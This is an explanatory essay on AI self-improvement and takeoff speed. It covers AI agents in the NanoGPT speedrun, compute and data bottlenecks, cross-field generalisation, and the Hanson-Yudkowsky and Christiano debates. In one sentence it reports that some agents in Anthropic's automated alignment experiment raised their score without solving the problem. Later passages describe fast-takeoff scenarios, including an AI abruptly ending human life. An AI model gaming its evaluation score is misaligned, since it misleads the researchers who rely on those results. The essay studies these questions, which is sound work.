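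The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1 per cent improvement costs a human $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The true cost could well be above $2,500. One contestant estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours METR counted for an average record. However, the agents' costs were probably higher than necessary, because METR gave them constant access to expensive chips and experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of the money. METR thinks a more efficient setup would not have raised the maximum speed-up much.

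METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest, where human labour since 2024 was worth about $250,000. The measurement does not cover people who use agents as assistants. It was also made after humans had been using up the available improvements for almost two years, and an AI had already set at least one earlier record.

### Tasks with and without cheap checks

The returns look much larger on code that nobody has already optimized. Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up a program that trains a small language model. In May 2025 its best model made the program about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 the figure was 52 times. According to Anthropic, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But a program that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with, unlike a record-holding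 NanoGPT program, which has little room left for improvement. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that newer models find many more of the available gains when a computer can check each one, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's research runs 52 times as fast.

Agents have also done well on a research question with an automatic score. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked as "automated alignment researchers". They studied how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance lost to weak supervision that a training method recovered. Human researchers spent seven days on known methods and recovered 23 per cent. The agents reached 97 per cent after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost around $18,000.

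That result came from an experiment on small models, and the agents' best method worked much less well on coding tasks. The method brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its own production models. Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. A search guided by an easily computed score is useful only as far as that score measures what the researchers want.

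No such score exists for a whole research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the resulting papers and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

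Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the agents could write and run the code, so they did not fail for lack of engineering skill.

### Research taste

Researchers call the skill of choosing what to test *taste*. Suppose one idea in 20 works and a laboratory can run 100 experiments. Testing ideas at random yields about five successes. A researcher who can recognise half of the bad ideas in advance, without rejecting any good ones, gets nine or ten, nearly double the output from the same number of experiments.

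Taste matters more as tests become more expensive. About 3 per cent of the changes Karpathy's agent tried succeeded, which was good enough because 700 five-minute tests cost less than $200 at $3 an hour for the chip. For the largest models, researchers can see the value of some training changes only after spending millions of dollars on computing. At a million dollars a test, 700 tests would cost $700 million. Researchers avoid most of this expense by testing ideas on small models first, but they then need to judge which results will hold at full size.

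The two NanoGPT contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power. Once an idea worked, turning it into a record was usually quick, and in one case took ten minutes. Even agents that write code very fast would save little time on that step.

METR cites a survey in which only four of 18 Anthropic staff thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improving the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues list AI's lack of taste as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck.

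Taste may improve with capability, since a model that predicts the results of experiments more accurately will also choose better ones. Ferreira and colleagues found some sign of this. When Opus 4.6 edited the training code, it improved the score by about 0.014, compared with about 0.010 for a much smaller model given the same time on the same chip. But the models were choosing changes to a program, and the score they were trying to improve was already set. Choosing which score to pursue is a different decision. Gideoni and colleagues made that decision when they restated their problem, and in their experiments it helped more than any improvement in the search.

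## Computing power, experiments and data as bottlenecks

A company that automated its researchers might soon have a hundred times as much research labour, but its stock of chips would grow much more slowly. The speedup in its software progress would depend on whether the extra labour could make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, like gas and electric heating, and *complements* if neither is much use alone, like left and right shoes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ per cent.

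Let K be the computing power available for research and L the research labour, with both equal to 1 today. If each has a weight of one half, the standard formula for research output is

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the *Cobb-Douglas* formula, √(K × L). A hundred times as many researchers on the same chips produce √100 = 10 times the output. If σ is 0.5, the output is 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L), and the same increase in researchers produces 2 ÷ 1.01 = 1.98 times the output. Adding more researchers can't raise this above 2, because 1/K stays at 1.

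| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with ρ = −0.2 (the third row), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. A decade of progress at the present speed would then take about four months, compared with five years if the speed only doubled. So complementary inputs don't by themselves rule out a fast takeoff.

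Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the elasticity σ also changes the condition for self-improvement to accelerate. The usual condition, a return to research r above 1, assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, that is true in the long run only if σ is above 1. If σ equals 1, r must be multiplied by labour's weight before it is compared with 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put the weight of computing power at about two thirds, its approximate share of research spending. Labour's weight is then one third, so r would have to exceed 3, and all their central estimates of r are lower. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software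 improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in each company's computing power per employee with changes in wages and the price of computing. Their first model gives σ = 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes. Their second model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless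 without extra experiments.

The two models disagree because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If a company also spends a larger share of its research budget on computing, this could mean that it bought many more calculations because they became cheap, as people do with substitutes, or that it spent more on experiments despite their higher price, as people do with things they can't manage without.

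The data aren't enough to tell which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a different way of calculating computing prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

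Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to get better evidence. A laboratory could give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or vary algorithms and training data separately to see which matters more. Ho and Whitfill doubt that this would settle the debate, partly because only a few companies can afford tests at the largest scale.

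Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would need very precise answers. In the example with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. A manager could easily confuse the two, yet having a hundred times as many researchers would multiply output by 1.98 in the first case and by 30 in the second.

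### How laboratories use their chips

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Most of the rest paid for experiments, along with synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. The total comes from investor documents that journalists had seen, and includes projections for the last quarter.

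The pattern is similar at two Chinese companies, where final training runs took about 23 per cent (MiniMax) and 12 per cent (Z.ai) of research computing spending. Denain and Wu (2026) based these figures, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, on documents that the companies published before selling shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Experiments often leave chips idle between runs, so their share of the calculations is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

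These figures show that experiments are a major input to AI research, but not whether better thinking could replace some of them. They also show how rough Whitfill and Wu's data are. At OpenAI, everything other than final training cost about nine times as much as final training, not a third as much. An error of this kind would distort their estimates only if the ratio changed over the years.

AI coding agents compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing used for internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, and it could now be anything from a small fraction to most of the total. AI agents' token use across the whole company, including departments such as marketing and finance, rose about 22-fold. OpenAI warns that these figures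 measure adoption, not research progress.

A company could use much more inference for coding and still have many chips left for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company that had automated its research would use only 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to run the AI researchers, and 35 per cent for their experiments. On this forecast, a company could have a very large AI workforce and still need most of its chips for other things.

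### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some better algorithms save much computing power only in large training runs, so they may not make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose that each further step in a model's quality requires ten times as much computing power with an old method and five times as much with a new one. The new method then needs half as much computing power as the old after one step, and less than a thousandth as much after ten.

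Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra computing power it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, so together they reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

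They then compared, at different sizes, LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence, with Transformers, the type behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest standard, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing power typical of notable AI models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. With the improvements that help equally at every size, the total reduction was about 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of this gain.

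Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of what leading models have. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling up or down by 25 per cent, but the exact factors could easily be wrong.

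If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, part of what looks like steady invention was growth in computing power. They illustrate this with a company that adopts one improved Transformer design and then trains ever larger models with it. The company's efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. If the company's computing power stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop too, because there were no new ideas behind it. New ideas might also be harder to recognise, since a method that will be valuable at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

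Cunningham and colleagues obtained r = 1 by assuming that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort triple every year. They also give a rate of 1.5-fold a year for algorithmic progress in small training runs. If efficiency improved at that rate on a fixed amount of computing power, r would be only about 0.37.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how progress could stall. In it, capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises.

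But they also give the best reply to this argument. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more computing power and looked for methods that would use it. If chips became scarce, or if an AI had to improve itself on a fixed number of them, researchers would have reason to look for different algorithms, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. We can't tell from the historical record how a leading laboratory would do with fixed computing power, because none has been in that position for long.

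### Data as a limit

"Algorithmic progress" usually means the improvement that remains after accounting for computing power, so it also includes better training data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data account for a large fraction of it. He thinks few changes to the algorithms themselves have had a massive effect in recent years. His main exception is training models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which also depends heavily on having good problems.

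Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested published training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 on small models to compare how much recipes and data had each contributed to progress. The oldest dataset contained only web pages that enough Reddit users had liked. The newest datasets draw on the whole internet and use trained programs to select the most useful pages. Most of the improvement came from the data, though they warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant.

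Some evidence points the other way. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, though the makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. These comparisons cover only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They don't cover the specialised problems and examples that companies now use in later stages, which are central to Millidge's argument.

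If Millidge is right, a million AI researchers could run short of training data. They could copy a new algorithm freely, but they would have to get data on how surgeons handle complications from surgeons. Ho and Whitfill therefore say that strong evidence for Millidge's view could make a software-only intelligence explosion seem less likely.

However, better data can also come from better thinking. Choosing which web pages to train on is a software problem, and AI systems can write practice problems and check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text gives a one-off gain, while AI may be able to automate much of the work on data for later stages of training. If so, data would tightly limit progress mainly in fields where answers are hard to check.

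### Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper experiments

Researchers can get more out of a fixed number of chips by running smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of the full size gives reliable answers, a laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, though, this only multiplies the number of experiments by a constant. The bottleneck returns once researchers have used up the gain, unless AI systems keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Small experiments may also miss the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable.

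Choosing experiments better has a similar limit. If one idea in 20 works, even perfect choices can multiply the number of successes by only 20. After that, progress can speed up only if the ideas become more valuable or testing them takes fewer resources.

The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality. If those chips can also run twice as many AI researchers, experiments and researchers double together, and it hardly matters how well one can replace the other.

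Whether this works depends on what researchers need to test. Suppose a laboratory's chips can train ten models a month that are as good as its best one. If efficiency doubles, it can train 20 models of that quality. But the laboratory will use the same improvement to build a better flagship model, and it can still train only ten a month that match the new one. Better algorithms therefore relieve the shortage if experiments on models of last year's quality are still informative, but not if useful experiments require models as good as the current best, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second model.

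AI systems are already finding ways to run models with less computing power, which frees chips for other work. In a July 2026 post about efficiency, OpenAI credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with making several such improvements autonomously. OpenAI said that each improvement may be limited by itself but that they add up.

### Growth spurts

If AI can help with only part of the work of training a model, progress may come in a *growth spurt* that later stalls. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose costs add up, so that overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies A₁ and A₂ through

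1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose that a task involves two processes that cost the same at first, and that AI halves the cost of the second every month but can't improve the first. Overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 11 per cent in the third and 6 per cent in the fourth. The cost of the second process still halves every month, but it now makes up so little of the total that further savings barely matter.

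A spurt can still be large. If the part that AI can improve makes up 90 per cent of the cost, overall efficiency can rise tenfold before it stalls. At the threefold yearly rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent progress, a tenfold gain would normally take about two years. If AI then learned to improve the remaining part, another spurt would follow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and least with designing new types of network, which requires expensive tests. A few months of rapid acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

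### Revenue and the supply of chips

The stock of chips barely changes over a few weeks, but over several years companies can buy more with the money that better models attract. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

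Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI laboratories have funded most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. The feedback from better models to more chips therefore depends on investors' expectations as well as the models' revenue. Spending on chips could grow faster than revenue while investors are optimistic, and slow if they lose confidence, even if the models are still improving.

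A single company can also expand by buying chips that others would have used. A laboratory with a tenth of the world's AI chips can grow tenfold this way, but after that it can grow only as fast as factories make new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that continued scaling would require world production of computing power to accelerate. That would take dramatic economic changes, because companies' yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Politics could also slow production growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

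## Whether gains in one field carry over to others

AI research could accelerate without AI becoming much better at medicine, law or diplomacy. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine excludes this possibility, because it requires the machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity from the start.

*General capability* is good performance across many fields that comes from methods the fields share. For example, a person who learns statistics can use it in medicine, insurance and baseball. A *bundle of special skills* can cover just as many fields, but the skills share no methods. A phone may play chess, plan routes and translate menus, but a better chess program won't improve its routes. Measuring a system's performance in each field can't distinguish the two. Researchers have to improve the system in one field and see whether it gets better in the others.

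### General insight or accumulated content

The best-known dispute about what makes a mind capable across many fields is between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of their 2011 debate. Yudkowsky defended a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines published research with some deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

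In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson thought the dispute depended on how many powerful insights into thinking *in general* remain undiscovered. If there are many, an AI built on one of them might find the next before anyone else. After several rounds it could learn so well that within weeks it knew more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought such insights were rare. He expected superintelligent machines to owe their breadth mainly to computing power and *content*, meaning a vast stock of specific knowledge. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10 per cent, that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

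Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he argued that five million years is too short for evolution to build complex new machinery in the brain. Human and chimpanzee brains must therefore differ little in design, yet chimpanzees play no part in the economy. If he is right, a small change to the general design of a mind can improve its performance in almost every field at once.

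Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it to keep accumulating. He added that chimpanzees don't do even simple jobs because most animals refuse to take orders, even ones they understand. Hanson is right that a human raised without culture would not build a rocket, but disobedience doesn't explain why no chimpanzee raised among people has learned algebra. Humans seem to have needed both a brain that could absorb culture and thousands of years to accumulate it.

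People who score well on tests of one kind of mental task tend to score well on others. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that powerful general insights exist. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes, such as differences in brain chemistry that affect every ability, and that nobody had shown that people with high scores have differently designed brains.

Hanson also cited the history of innovation, where he said most of the value comes from many small improvements. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools meant to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated video conferencing and linked documents. It then lost most of its funding and broke up, without becoming radically more productive. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community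 of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the human brain had succeeded where Engelbart failed largely because its gains fed back so quickly into further gains.

### How their predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, compares their predictions with what happened. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. He had dismissed the approach, which Hanson had found plausible, and today's language models don't need Cyc's database.

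Hanson did better on most of the other points. He expected AI designs to converge, and one kind of neural network, the Transformer, now dominates. Engineers can sometimes average the parameters of two related networks to get one that combines what both had learned, whereas Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have great difficulty sharing what they had learned. He thought two AIs that had each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect store their thoughts in different languages. Yudkowsky also guessed that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Nobody has proved him wrong, but AI progress since 2012 has relied on enormous growth in computing power.

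These results only partly support Hanson's view of content. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recalled that Hanson's model seemed to imply that deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need its own custom engineering. Transformers handle text, speech and images with much the same design, so the method is general, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But the information in a Transformer comes from huge amounts of data, which fits Hanson's view. A better method could therefore improve AI in many fields at once, while fields with little data would still lag. Because companies can copy methods, the gains are also less likely to stay with one developer.

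### Generalists, specialists and trade-offs

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong raised the possibility that generalists will always perform far worse than specialists. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that computers had already won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence. He still believed general intelligence was possible, but thought people might be overestimating how likely it was.

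In Armstrong's model, an AI's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. Suppose three designs take equal effort to build. A generalist with scores of (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, a partial specialist with (20, 20, 5) has 2,000, and a social specialist with (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. In this case the social specialist is the best one to build, even though multiplying the scores penalises any serious weakness.

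Joining two specialists may not solve the problem, because they could interfere with each other. If a social specialist and a spatial one combined without loss, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes that interference reduces this to (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than the social specialist has alone.

Wei Dai, who discussed the post with Armstrong, objected that evolution should then have produced a world of specialists. Instead, humans learned chemical engineering and programming before any species evolved specifically to do them. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning may help a lot, but that this doesn't mean more would help much further.

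AI systems since 2014 have weakened Armstrong's case. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as good at editing training code as a classical optimiser was at tuning the code's settings, and it also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Combining specialists has also proved easier than in his example, because a language model can run a chess program instead of playing well itself. His model still shows how an AI could become powerful without being good at everything.

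The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2017 that a mind cannot become more general without getting worse at some tasks. He extended the no free lunch theorem, which Chollet also used to argue against an intelligence explosion, into a broader principle about minds and organisms. No animal is the fittest in every environment, because adapting to one usually means becoming less fit for another. Hoel thinks minds face the same trade-off, so specialists will outcompete any generalist. He has since acknowledged that single AI systems can do many different tasks well, but he still considers true superintelligence impossible.

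In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura accepts that trade-offs exist but sees no reason to think they stop machines at the human level. Many of the limits on human brains are biological. A baby's head must fit through the birth canal, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would fire at random. A data centre also needs power and cooling, but it can be as large as its owners can afford. Kaura also points out that people who are good at one mental task are usually good at others, whereas a strict trade-off would make them worse at others.

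Engineers designing a lorry must give up some speed to carry more weight, yet any modern lorry is faster than an ox cart and can carry more. Similarly, Hoel's principle would limit AI to the human level only if human minds were already close to the best possible compromise, and he has not shown that they are.

Even so, Kaura's reply doesn't show that AI will improve in every field at once. A reader of Kaura's post argued that if minds must be made of many specialised parts, people will have to improve those parts separately. AI would then improve gradually, and different systems would be good at different things. A sudden takeoff in every field is easier to imagine if one simple method underlies them all.

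### A common factor in benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats general capability as a single number. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI described the method in 2025. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points more capable 88 per cent. Because the formula gives each model a single capability score, C, it can fit the data well only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others.

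Gains in one field largely carry over to others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one factor explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation in language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks, and three explained about 97 per cent. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed a newer set of benchmarks and again found a strong general factor. He also found a smaller pattern, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most. Relative to their general level, these models were better at tasks that require an AI to take many steps on its own, and worse at vision and mathematics.

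A common factor doesn't prove that skills share a method, because a shared resource can produce the same correlation. Hanson's objection about human intelligence tests applies here too. If one company divides its budget equally among 20 unrelated skills and a rival does the same with twice the money, the rival's model will do better on all 20. A single factor will explain the difference, even though no skill has helped another. Real companies do spend more on data and computing power for each new model. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

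The cause of the correlation matters for takeoff. If models improve in every field because of shared methods, progress that begins in software should spread to other fields. If they improve because companies spend more on every field, other fields might lag when an AI works only on software and mathematics.

### Training on tasks with clear answers

Training experiments are better evidence, because researchers can train a model in one field and test it in others. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields.

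Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, either by having them imitate worked solutions or by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The copies trained by imitation often got worse in other fields, while those trained by reinforcement learning improved in other fields too. Reinforcement learning changed the model's general behaviour less, so part of its advantage was probably that the model forgot less.

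How much training in one field helps in another also depends on what the model already knows. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on 92,000 problems from six fields. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on problems from other fields, which the researchers attribute to how often those subjects appear in pretraining text. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables were different, and models had to train on each of these fields directly to improve much at it.

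These experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones, and a computer could still check the answers to most of their tests. They are therefore stronger evidence that gains in mathematics carry over to physics problems than that they carry over to running a hospital. Leading models in 2026 were similarly uneven. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 agents did all the engineering for two research papers but could not satisfy the original authors.

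Developers can also train models directly on work that has no single right answer. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues had a language model grade medical answers against a checklist, and used the grades as rewards. This improved the answers, but someone first has to decide what belongs on the checklist. Progress would probably be slower in fields where experts disagree about that. On present evidence, a takeoff that started in software would reach mathematics and parts of science fairly easily, and fields without clear answers later.

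### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so research could accelerate even if broad capability barely changed. They admit that this division is too clean, since skills useful for improving algorithms also help with mathematics and programming in general.

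The *pass-through* is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability accelerates only if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by a larger factor than the pass-through falls.

For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 4 per cent a month and the pass-through is 0.5, so broad capability grows by 2 per cent a month. Self-improvement then makes the algorithms about a thousand times more efficient and raises the growth rate of efficiency to 16 per cent a month. The table shows how fast broad capability would grow at that point for different values of the pass-through.

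| Pass-through after the thousandfold gain | Monthly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Monthly growth in broad capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unchanged) | 16% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.125 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.0625 | 16% | 1% |

In the last row, AI research moves four times as fast as before, while broad capability grows half as fast. The group's equation also implies that broad capability slows down, because its sum is 0.9, which is below 1. The research feedback contributes 1.2, since each 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by 1.2 per cent, and the falling pass-through subtracts 0.3.

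Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the pass-through to overall capability stays roughly constant, because ECI scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of computing power. But the ECI is based on benchmarks, so it could keep rising even if the pass-through to less measurable work were falling. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a lack of data holds back other practical fields.

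Evidence from the economy is hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These results could reflect a low pass-through, or firms that had capable AI available but hadn't yet learned to use it.

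A takeoff confined to fields with clear answers could still have large effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it might solve old problems in mathematics and lead to new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields advanced slowly. The takeoff might also spread. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use. AI could then improve quickly even in fields where data are scarce.

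## The arguments for a fast and for a gradual takeoff

People who expect a fast or a gradual takeoff mostly agree that AI will eventually far exceed human ability, but they disagree about what the world will look like just before that. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that weaker AI systems would already have transformed the economy by then. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly ended human life.

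### Premises for a fast takeoff

1. *A modest change in the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do.*

Yudkowsky again relies on the small difference in design between human and chimpanzee brains. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet the same kind of brain later designed nuclear power stations.

Christiano answers that evolution never selected for technology. A process that selects for one trait can improve it steadily while other traits change abruptly. Chimpanzees are nearly useless to the economy because evolution didn't select their ancestors for economic usefulness. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly. If general reasoning is valuable, developers will build it in as early as they can, in systems that are still much weaker than people.

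Yudkowsky called it very plausible that the first general systems would be weaker than humans. But he doubted that it would take five years to get from such a system to something far more powerful once a company gave it 100 times as much computing power. He also insisted that the human case shows that small changes can have very wide effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts this and asks whether AI developers would overlook such changes. If developers try each change as soon as they can, its effects will appear early, in weak systems, but a change that everybody misses until systems are strong could have a sudden effect.

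*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to distrust the analogy. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so before culture existed, only genes passed improvements on. Even if just a ten-thousandth of what each human generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers already keep the data, code and trained models of earlier systems, so AI can't get the same boost by starting to do so. This rules out one way AI could repeat the human jump, but some other small change might still produce one.

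2. *People can copy a machine and run it faster.*

A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, but a company that has trained one artificial researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends could increase the number of artificial researchers 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If AI systems already did as much research as people, total research effort would be 13 times as large a year later. Forethought concludes that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

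Using 13 times as much research labour would produce less than 13 times as much progress if ideas get harder to find or experiments need scarce chips. The 25-fold figure also depends on growth in computing power. Forethought attributes only about a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency to better algorithms, and most of the rest of the 25-fold figure comes from larger training runs.

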